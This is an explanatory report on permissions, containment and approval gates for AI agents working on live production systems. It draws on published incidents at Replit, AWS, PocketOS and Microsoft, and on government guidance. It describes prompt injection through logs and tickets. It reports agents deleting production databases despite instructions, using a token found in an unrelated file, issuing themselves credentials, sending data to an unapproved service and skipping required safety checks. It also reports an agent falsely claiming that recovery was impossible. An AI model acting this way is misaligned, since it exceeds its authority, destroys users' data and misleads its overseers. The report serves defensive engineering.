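# Privilege controls and containment for AI agents operating on production systems

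## What it means to give an AI agent access to production

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A production system is a live system that real users or business processes depend on, such as a shop's payment service, rather than a test or staging copy. Companies now let agents investigate outages on production systems, change configurations and run commands that used to come only from engineers and their scripts. The deployer is the organisation that gives an agent this access and answers for the result.

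Privilege controls determine which actions an agent is allowed to take. Containment is broader and covers every control that limits what an agent can reach and how far its harmful actions can spread. A wrong command that may take up an engineer's afternoon in a test copy can lock out every customer or permanently erase records on the live system.

### From alert to repair

Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud*, a product announcement from November 2026, opens with an inventory API, which other programs use to check what is in stock, starting to return errors. The application runs on one company's cloud and reads its data from a database on another's, so the fault could be in either. Suppose the deployer has an agent on call and a restart turns out to fix the problem.

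The alert goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, offers it tools and passes on its requests. The harness assembles a prompt from the deployer's standing instructions, the text of the alert and a list of tools with descriptions. The model can only take in and produce text, so it cannot connect to the inventory service directly. It outputs a request, in a format the harness can parse, to read the last half-hour of the service's log. A request to run a command, query a service or change something is called a tool call.

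To carry out the call, the harness presents the logging service with a credential, a key or token that proves who is calling and what that caller may do. The harness adds the returned log lines to the prompt, and the model produces its next request. After a few rounds, the prompt shows that the application cannot reach the database, the database looks healthy, and an engineer moved it to a new address an hour ago. The model hypothesizes that the application still holds connections to the old address and that a restart would make it open new ones.

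So far the agent has only read. A restart is a mutation, an action that changes the state of a system, and most designs apply stricter controls from this point. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, describes a similar case in which a service slows down after a deployment. The agent may look up recent changes and run a few well-chosen queries, but every write has to pass policy checks. The change is then applied to a small part of the system first and is reversed if set conditions are met. Such a check is a policy gate if it is outside the agent's control and allows or refuses each proposed action. The gate, or a person behind it, can require a dry run, in which the tool reports which copies of the service the restart would stop, in what order and for how long, without stopping them.

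If the gate lets the request through, the harness sends the command, the cloud platform restarts the service, and the agent reads the error rate again. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes such a loop in AI Operator, Google's agent for production alerts. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running.) After a repair, the agent waits a set time, finishes if the alert has cleared, and otherwise starts a new investigation.

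The damage an agent can do depends heavily on its credential. If the token that permits a restart also permits deletion, the harness can pass on a deletion just as easily. The blast radius is the most damage that one wrong action, or one series of them, can do. It tends to be wide when an agent has ambient authority, which is permission it holds because of where it runs or whose account it uses, regardless of the task. For example, an agent that an engineer starts in her own terminal can often do whatever she can. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule this out because a single errant prompt could bring down global infrastructure if the agent had a developer's standing credentials. Under least privilege, by contrast, an identity holds only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The inventory agent could then read the logs and metrics of two systems and restart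 one of them, and it would lose the permission to restart when the incident closed.

### Error and manipulation

The agent can cause damage without an attacker. It might restart a service with a similar name by mistake. Or the database might have been struggling after all, and the restart makes every copy of the application reconnect at once and overwhelms it. Most of the damage documented so far seems to have involved no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those cases, the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite that shares a database with the live site.

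That count is based on public reports and covers browser agents and cryptocurrency wallets as well as operations agents. The true share of attacks could be higher, because victims may not notice or disclose some of them. Still, the team's experiments are consistent with the count. When the team rebuilt incidents offline and ran agents on five current models through them, the agents on every model caused more harm in the incidents without an attacker than in those with prompt injection.

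The main form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a ticket or log line, redirect its behaviour. Outsiders write part of a log, even though it looks like an internal record. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks on debugging agents, describes the usual route. When a user's input makes an application fail, the application typically writes an error line containing that input. A stranger can therefore type a sentence into an online shop's search box and, if it causes an error, put it in front of a model that has permission to restart the shop. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* extends the point to tickets, runbooks (written repair procedures) and chat transcripts, where an attacker who can influence the text doesn't need to break into the tool.

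In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection has no simple fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, the intruder types database commands into a form field. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model doesn't enforce that separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, including both the deployer's instructions and anything a stranger has inserted. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

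The phrase adapts an established term, "confused deputy", which means a program with high privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes what changes when the deputy is an agent. The agent's decisions depend on a prompt and partly on chance, its authority is delegated through a chain of people, services and sub-agents, and the hostile request arrives as content in a document, an email or a tool's reply. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, and the agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and executes the payment.

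A colleague can also manipulate an agent by asking openly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical update agent with broad write access across company devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even when the person asking has no right to delete them.

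Microsoft's engineers, describing the company's own operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, point out that a command the model made up and a command an attacker injected are the same at the moment of execution. If the agent's credential cannot delete the database, the agent cannot delete it, whether it has misread a log or followed a planted instruction. A filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions helps only against manipulation. Wang and colleagues note that their rebuilds without an attacker contained no injected instruction for such a filter to find.

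A permission that leaves enough margin for an agent's errors may not leave enough against an attacker. An error causes harm more or less by accident, while an attacker looks for the worst action available and may combine permissions that seem harmless individually, such as reading customer records and sending web requests. Egress control, which limits the network destinations the agent's environment can reach, is meant to prevent that combination. According to David C, an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. A deployer who sets permissions with that case in mind will also guard against many errors. Permissions alone cannot prevent harm from permitted actions, such as restarting the right service at the busiest hour.

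### How an agent differs from a script and from an administrator

Companies have automated repairs for decades, and administrators have always made mistakes, so much of the existing discipline carries over to AI agents. Microsoft's engineers observe that human operators also work under scoped identities, change control and audit trails, and that no one gives them root access (full control of a machine) on a promise to be careful.

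A script that restarts the inventory service does only that. A colleague can read it beforehand, and if it contains a mistake, it will usually make the same mistake in the same conditions. An agent's next command does not exist until the model produces it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of chance in the model, differences in the surrounding text or changes in the environment. One clean trial run is therefore weak evidence about the next run. In one of Wang and colleagues' rebuilds, where a project's tests ran against the production database, current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions.

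An administrator's behaviour also varies, but slowly enough for colleagues to follow. According to Microsoft, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident and change its plan between any two of them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore expect failures to spread faster and further than with human operators, and the six agencies warn that agents can act too fast for the people monitoring them to keep up. Slowing the agent until someone can approve each step would remove much of the reason for using it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) treats the reduction in step-by-step supervision as part of the product, so permissions, records of actions and points at which a person can halt the work have to replace that supervision.

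An agent can also produce the same effect in several ways. To restart the inventory service, it might call a restart tool, write a short program that contacts the cloud platform directly, or edit a configuration file that causes the platform to restart the service. A rule that blocks only the restart tool leaves the other routes open. Microsoft's engineers found such a gap in their own system, where an action they had blocked in one tool was still available through another execution channel. A skilled administrator knows the alternatives too, but most would ask someone if a command were refused. A deployer cannot count on an agent to do that, and so has to enforce the limit at the service or in the credential's permissions, where it applies to every route.

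### Why an instruction is a request and a permission is a limit

Suppose the deployer instructs an agent never to restart the payment service. The harness puts that instruction into the prompt, which makes a restart less likely but cannot rule it out, because the rest of the prompt also influences what the model produces. The cloud platform, however, can enforce a permission. When the agent's call arrives, the platform checks the credential's rights and refuses the call if they don't include restarting the service. Neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning affects that check.

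Wang and colleagues tested how much the wording of instructions and warnings can reduce the harm an agent does. Most of the harm remained when they repeated the rule to the agent. A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests drop the production database, lowered harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. Good instructions are worth writing, but such a warning requires someone to know the hazard already, and 2% is a lot when the action is irreversible and the agent works on thousands of incidents. Two of the defences the team took from the incident reports, user confirmation and software that tracks where data flows, eliminated harm in their tests.

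A software control also has to be one the agent can't change or disable. If the agent can edit the file that holds the rule, or stop the process that checks it, the rule is again only a request that the agent can ignore. Microsoft's engineers reached this conclusion and moved enforcement out of the agent's environment. Permissions also need to be rechecked while the agent runs. The six agencies describe systems that check permissions only at start-up and then continue to honour an approval that is no longer valid.

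Permissions are less precise than instructions. A credential can allow an agent to restart the inventory service, but it cannot easily require the agent to check first that the database is healthy. Deployers therefore write instructions to guide the agent's ordinary work and set permissions to limit what it can do in the worst case.

### Who runs such agents, and the order of the work

Google's AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Its autonomy levels let it repair minor incidents by itself but require an engineer's approval for critical operations. Microsoft offers Azure SRE Agent to customers and is previewing connectors that let the agent trace faults into Amazon's and Google's clouds. At a small firm, the agent may be a coding assistant with production credentials, as at DataTalks.Club, where Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the production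 stack.

Independent evidence lags behind this use. Bilal and colleagues found 13 operational systems in the literature up to August 2026. Eight were read-only, five could propose or carry out limited changes, and none demonstrated broad control, from diagnosis through change to verification, under independent assurance. Google's figure is self-reported and counts runs without measuring how many repairs were correct.

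A deployer first decides whether the agent should have access at all, using safeguard criteria, which are stated conditions that an agent or its controls must meet before the deployer grants or widens access. If the agent should have access, the deployer scopes it by giving the agent its own identity with the permissions its task needs. The deployer then isolates the environment where the agent runs and keeps credentials out of it. It makes sense to choose which actions need a person's approval only after these steps, because an approval rule achieves little if the agent can bypass it with an administrator's key found in a file. Some wrong actions will pass all of these checks, so the deployer also needs ways to stop the agent and undo what it has done. The deployer tests the agent and its controls together before access begins and again whenever either changes. The deployer then has to account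 to others, such as customers, who cannot see inside its systems and may ask for outside validation, a check by people the deployer does not control that its safeguards exist and work.

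## How agents have damaged production systems

Three cases of coding agents disrupting live systems became public between July 2025 and April 2026. They happened at SaaStr, a community for software founders that was building an app on the Replit platform; at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS); and at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Microsoft has also described four failures of Azure SRE Agent. No public account of these seven cases mentions an attacker. Each time, the agent had an ordinary task and enough access to do something the task didn't call for.

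### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build apps by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted his app's database. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, and according to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

The agent could write to the app's only database. Replit used the same database for development and live data at the time, which Lemkin had not realised, so any change the agent made during development also changed the live records. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands that removed 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

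The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr found no way to enforce one on Replit and considers this a problem with every vibe-coding platform. A separate live database would have helped more, because the agent could then have damaged only a development copy, even if it ignored all eleven warnings.

The agent also nearly prevented the recovery. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function could not restore it. Lemkin found that the rollback did work, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback, including for database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he knows now.

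The lasting harm was small. The Stack considers "production" a grand word for a quickly made pet project, and notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts, so the order of events depends largely on his account. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this unacceptable. NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a postmortem.

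Masad's team started giving apps separate development and production databases within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from development, including deleted tables and columns, to the production database. A mistaken deletion could therefore still delete production data, but only after a person publishes the app.

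### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a live system in mid-December. The sources said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the infrastructure the system ran on. The interruption to the system lasted 13 hours.

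The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports the newspaper's finding that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a similar description from Amazon, which said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

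The two sides differ more on how serious the harm was. Amazon calls the interruption brief and extremely limited. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Amazon told The Decoder that the region is in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. All of this is consistent with a 13-hour outage of one minor service.

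AWS has not made public how it restored the service. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards", but in its reply it names only mandatory peer review for production access.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Several employees confirmed it to the newspaper, and a senior one described both outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". In a published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's earlier comments were less absolute. The company had said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and in a statement to The Decoder it mentioned safeguards added after "these events", in the plural.

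Those statements would be consistent if something did go wrong with Q Developer but only on an internal system. Amazon has not confirmed that, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its claim. A later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, again attributes at least two AWS incidents to AI coding assistants. Amazon confirmed the December outage to Reuters. For the other incident, there are only unnamed employees' accounts and a denial, and nobody outside the company can currently tell which is right.

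### Whether "user error" and "agent error" are rival explanations

Amazon attributes the December outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on). It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Part of this is right, since a role that permits deleting an environment permits it for anyone who uses the role. Conventional software can also do far more damage. According to Engadget, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo.

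However, if the Financial Times has the sequence right, the engineers asked for certain changes and Kiro came up with the deletion, whereas a script would have deleted something only if someone had written that step. In that case, the outage required both the misconfigured role, which made the deletion possible, and Kiro's decision to delete. AWS would have refused the command if the role had been narrower, and nobody would have noticed how broad the role was if Kiro's plan had been more cautious.

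Which explanation of the outage is right depends on whether an engineer knew the deletion was coming, and that is not public. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, so either someone approved the deletion or someone had set Kiro to proceed without asking. Approval would make the outage look much more like an ordinary human misjudgement. If Kiro was running unattended, the engineer's mistake was to allow that, and the agent decided to make the deletion.

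Amazon's claim of coincidence is harder to accept. According to Engadget, the company's leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. The more often engineers let an agent use their roles, the more often an agent will be using a role that is too broad. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if mistakes are equally common with and without them, the company would still need to restrict the role, which a deployer can do without settling who was to blame.

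### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company's cloud host. To do so, it searched for a key and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume holding the production database in nine seconds.

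Crane had created that key, an API token, to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete production data. He writes in his post that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab partly disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project, and Crane's had the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

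A token confined to staging would have stopped the deletion, but Crane needed to manage the domains of live services. None of the three token types Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of operation, so a narrower token that still covered production might have allowed the same request. Abdelwahab also describes a login for third-party apps that has more detailed permissions.

The API also deleted volumes immediately and without asking for confirmation, whereas anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week later that API deletions now have the same 48-hour window.

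The harm fell mainly on PocketOS's customers, which are car rental firms. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### How much data PocketOS recovered, and when

Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they describe different days. When Crane published his long post on Saturday 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he was running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not say whether it could recover anything newer. Articles based on the post repeated this. One of them, reproduced as the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), predicts a recovery lasting weeks. It also dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a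 Saturday. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists significant data loss.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday 26 April, according to Mason Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* shows Crane's announcement dated 27 April, perhaps because of a time difference. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the time from deletion to recovery at two days.

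These figures are compatible. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. The often-repeated 30 hours is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post, and the 30 minutes cover only the restoration.

PocketOS appears to have recovered all its data. Abdelwahab writes that the company is back up "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. Crane confirmed the recovery and reported no remaining gap. No outsider has checked the restored database, but the customer and the vendor had opposing interests, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page now also mentions the recovery. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, but on Saturday Crane did not know whether they would help him.

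### What an agent's confession can show

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Many headlines called this a confession. Replit's agent had given Lemkin a similar explanation, writing that it had "panicked".

When a user angrily asks an agent about a deletion, the agent's reply is, like any other output, a prediction from the text so far, including the commands and the user's question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes this point and adds that agents can be sycophantic, so an accusation may well produce an apology. The apology would probably read much the same if the deletion had happened for another reason.

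An agent's account of the damage it caused can be unreliable. Replit's agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but the project was nine days old. It also wrote that recovery was impossible, but a rollback worked.

The PocketOS reply quotes a rule against destructive commands in *git*, a tool that tracks versions of code. The reply applies the rule to the deletion of a storage volume through a web request, which is not a git command, and Crane accepts that reading. He can show that his configuration contained safety rules and that the deletion happened anyway, which is enough for his argument that instructions do not enforce anything. The claim that the agent guessed wrongly about staging is plausible, and Abdelwahab also thinks that agents often confuse staging with production, but it remains a hypothesis. Records of the commands, and of any text the model produced before it ran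 them, would be better evidence.

### Four failures of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's engineers published the failures that made them redesign their operations agent. They reported no outage or theft resulting from these failures.

One incident occurred during an early test in which an agent was supposed to propose code changes. The harness had given it a short-lived credential for the code-hosting service, which expired. The agent read the harness's source code to learn how the login procedure worked, then started a login itself. It asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later use. The harness was supposed to control the agent's authority, but nothing separated the agent from the software that issued its credentials. Human approval was also a weak safeguard, since a person who is used to approving logins may not ask who started one.

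In another test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and sent the image there. Its instructions prohibited this, but the network didn't block it. The image was test material, but with a real alert the agent could have sent customer data to an unvetted company, and Microsoft could not have retrieved it.

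During an investigation, an agent found a credential that someone had left in a customer's code. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its long-term memory with a note never to use it. Despite the note, the credential was now exposed in two more places, and a team replacing leaked credentials would not normally look in either. No control had removed the credential from the text before the model received it.

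In the remaining case, the agent's task was to shut down virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent in the cloud. It had permission to do so but was instructed to complete five safety checks first. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent judged the situation similar to an earlier case in its memory, where a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down. Microsoft had an approval policy, but it did not cover the route the action took, so the checks were only an instruction and the agent could proceed without completing the last two.

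In most of these cases, the agent hit an obstacle. At Microsoft the obstacles were an expired credential, a missing tool and a failed logging service; at PocketOS, a credential mismatch; and at Replit, empty query results. Each time, the agent improvised where a careful engineer would probably have stopped to ask. Abdelwahab has seen that agents on Railway also tend to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes make it worse. These cases suggest that trials in which everything works will miss much of the danger, and that a control needs to hold when a service it relies on is down.

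### Which control would have changed the outcome

In every case, a single control outside the agent would have prevented or reduced the harm. The companies themselves adopted several of these controls. The narrower role at AWS is an inference from Amazon's diagnosis. The gate for virtual machines is also an inference, because Microsoft currently sends every change to a person for approval and is still developing a more selective check.

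| Case | Control | Effect | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A separate live database that the agent cannot write to | Prevents the deletion of live records | The agent deletes a table in development and the user publishes the change |
| AWS Cost Explorer | A role without the right to delete the environment | Prevents the deletion, if the Financial Times account is right | The agent makes another harmful change that the role permits |
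| PocketOS | A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Limits the harm to an outage until someone undoes the deletion | The agent uses the same token for something that has no delay |
| Azure SRE Agent: self-acquired credential | Login software and credentials kept outside the agent's environment | Prevents the agent from issuing itself a credential | The agent misuses permissions it properly holds |
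| Azure SRE Agent: image sent outside | Egress control that blocks unapproved destinations | Prevents the upload | Data leaves through an approved destination |
| Azure SRE Agent: memorised secret | A filter that removes secrets before text reaches the model | Limits the spread of the secret | The filter fails to recognise a secret |
| Azure SRE Agent: virtual machine | A policy gate that refuses a shutdown unless all five checks have current results | Prevents this shutdown | All five checks pass and the shutdown is still wrong |

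None of the controls requires a better model. But it is easy to pick the right control once the accident is known, and a company that had added every control in the table would still have to find the gaps in its own systems.

These seven cases also cannot show how often agents cause damage, because none of the companies has published a total to compare them with, such as the number of sessions in which agents held production credentials. There is also no matching figure for engineers doing the same work, so the cases cannot be used to test Amazon's claim that AI tools are no more error-prone, or the opposite claim.

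Publicized incidents are also a poor sample. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views when ABC News reported on it, the AWS outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper, and Microsoft volunteered its failures. Most companies have little reason to disclose theirs. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume, but the loss attracted none of the attention that PocketOS received. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The thread does not establish whether an agent, a script or a person sent the request.

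Public cases probably also overrepresent sudden deletions, because a missing database is easy to notice. A credential copied into an agent's memory may cause no visible trouble for months, and people may never trace the trouble back to it.

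## Deciding whether an agent should have the access at all

As far as the public accounts show, nobody at SaaStr, AWS or PocketOS deliberately gave an agent the power it used. A deployer can decide whether to grant such power before configuring anything, but needs to know whether a fixed script could do the task, what the worst single action the agent could take would be, whether anyone could preview or reverse that action, and who would be responsible for it.

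### The questions to ask about a task

An agent is useful when the next step depends on what the last one revealed. When an engineer can write down the steps beforehand, a script does the same work more predictably. Google's reliability engineers adopted this as a principle. Malesevic and Heiser write in *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations* that operations do not need to move to AI if conventional software already automates them well, or easily could. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that fixed workflows suit some tasks better. A deployer can split a task so that the agent investigates and proposes a repair, and a script with a fixed target carries it out.

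The worst action an agent can take depends on its credential, not its task description. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, part of the Azure SRE Agent documentation, gives an example. An agent with the standard Contributor role on a resource group (a set of cloud resources that a company manages together) can manage everything in the group, while a custom role limits it to the actions on a list. A deployer who grants Contributor just to have one service restarted should therefore judge the decision as if it were handing over the whole group, even though the product refuses to run delete commands.

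IMDA separates the severity of a possible harm from its likelihood. Harm is more severe when the agent has access to sensitive data or permission to write, and when the business tolerates little error. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside material. A deployer can work out most of the severity from the permissions, but the likelihood depends on model behaviour that is hard to predict. When one is high and the other is low, it is safer to base the decision on severity.

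Some changes are easy to undo in the software, but their effects are not. IMDA's example is a change that triggers a contract or a sale. A preview can reveal some of these effects, and Google requires a dry-run mode in every system its agents may use. However, a dry run predicts what a command will do and cannot show whether the command is the right remedy. The prediction also becomes less reliable as conditions change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that taking a group of servers out of traffic may be low-risk on a normal day and high-risk when the region is at its busiest.

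Someone also has to accept responsibility in advance for the worst action the agent could take, and if nobody will, the deployer has a good reason to refuse the access. In IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, a "use case owner" confirms that an agent's task is appropriate and remains accountable for its use, while a separate risk team advises on access rights. If the agent comes from a vendor, IMDA recommends specifying in the contract who is responsible for security and performance, and reconsidering the deployment if gaps remain.

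Dayos, a software company whose experience IMDA also describes, scored every type of internal IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer's approval. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

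The scoring is easy to copy, but the lowest tier shows that a reversible action can still do lasting harm. An engineer can cancel a password reset that went to an impostor, but cannot undo the disclosure of anything the impostor read in the meantime. Dayos audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, which may be too late. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate.

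### What the six agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026. They sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** The agent has more rights than it needs, or someone steals its identity. In one scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gains the agent's power to approve payments.
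- **Design and configuration:** The set-up is weak from the start, for example because nobody checked what rights an outside component brings with it.
- **Behaviour:** The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
- **Structural:** Failures spread between connected agents and tools, as when one agent invents a result and the next treats it as fact.
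- **Accountability:** Several agents contribute to a decision, their logs are fragmented, and investigators cannot establish which one caused the error.

Refusing access addresses the privilege risk directly. It also limits the harm from the other four risks, because a misbehaving agent can damage much less without write access.

The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as cutting back or dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. They do not define "low-risk" and expect deployers to classify actions themselves by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

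This advice is hard to read as a permanent ban on everything else, because the second half of the guidance covers how agents should take high-impact actions. The agencies recommend short-lived credentials for these actions and a person's approval for system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. For high-stakes actions, they recommend that several agents agree and a person also approve.

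They also recommend widening access in phases and revoking it after failures. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move on to riskier work by itself. The more plausible reading is therefore that low-risk tasks are the starting point and people decide on each step beyond them. Still, the "only" in the introduction is unqualified, and a cautious deployer could fairly take it literally.

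Appendix A lists security measures that should exist before any agent is deployed. Access rights should cover only the resources, operations and times a role needs. Credentials that expire when the job ends should replace permanent ones. The deployer should set up a sandbox (an environment closed off from other systems), encryption and request rate limits. It should also check its suppliers' components, model likely attacks, and rehearse its response to an incident.

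PocketOS would have failed the first of these measures because Crane's token was not limited to the operations he needed. To meet it, he would have had to find a narrower kind of access or keep the token away from the agent. The agencies also want owners to fully understand what they build into their systems and accept the risks. This is harder to satisfy, because a deployer can fully understand an agent's permissions but probably not its model, and the agencies themselves describe agents' decisions as opaque elsewhere.

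Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want deployers to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. During an outage, that could mean restarting a service one copy at a time, even though restarting every copy at once would end the outage sooner.

### Whether Google and Microsoft contradict this advice

Google and Microsoft run agents on systems that few people would call low-risk, but their rules for risky actions are close to the agencies'. Microsoft lets its agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every write, and blocks deletions. Google's AI Operator also needs approval for critical operations.

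Both companies also rely on tooling and staff that many deployers lack. Google requires infrastructure tools that cannot take down production by themselves, whoever calls them. Before an agent takes servers out of traffic, separate software checks that the rest have enough spare capacity. The agent may handle a type of incident autonomously only after it has performed well on past incidents whose correct repair human experts have verified. An on-call engineer takes over when the agent cannot find the cause. Microsoft rebuilt its agent's controls after seeing them fail.

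A small firm without these things could give an agent the same task and run a much higher risk. The agencies write for government, critical infrastructure and industry in general, so they cannot assume a reader has Google's capacity checks. Much of the apparent conflict comes from this difference in assumptions.

The companies and the agencies still differ in two ways. Under a strict reading of the agencies' advice, even a read-only agent at Microsoft or Google may fall outside it, because production logs often contain sensitive data. The companies also give efficiency more weight than the agencies do. Microsoft's engineers argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want to keep operating costs steady while the pace of software development grows up to fourfold.

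Google's own figures support read access more strongly than write access. In an A/B test, which compares incidents with and without a tool, AI-generated hypotheses about the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that automatically gather evidence cut it by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. Both tools help mostly by finding and presenting information. The paper gives no comparable figure for AI Operator's autonomous repairs. Both companies sell AI products, and no outsider has confirmed these results.

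A deployer also needs someone who can do the task when the agent cannot. The principles that Malesevic and Heiser list require a backup, automated or manual, and a continuity plan for AI failures. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual repair skills that don't scale. IMDA is more worried that staff will lose those skills and that the business will suffer as a result. Google may be able to build automated backups for its agents, but for most companies the backup is an engineer who still knows how to make the repair. A deployer that no longer has such an engineer should be slower to grant access.

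### Who has to follow the guidance

None of the three sets of government guidance is a law, and none binds private deployers by itself. Legal audit duties are separate. But a customer could write some of the recommendations into a contract if someone can test whether the deployer follows them.

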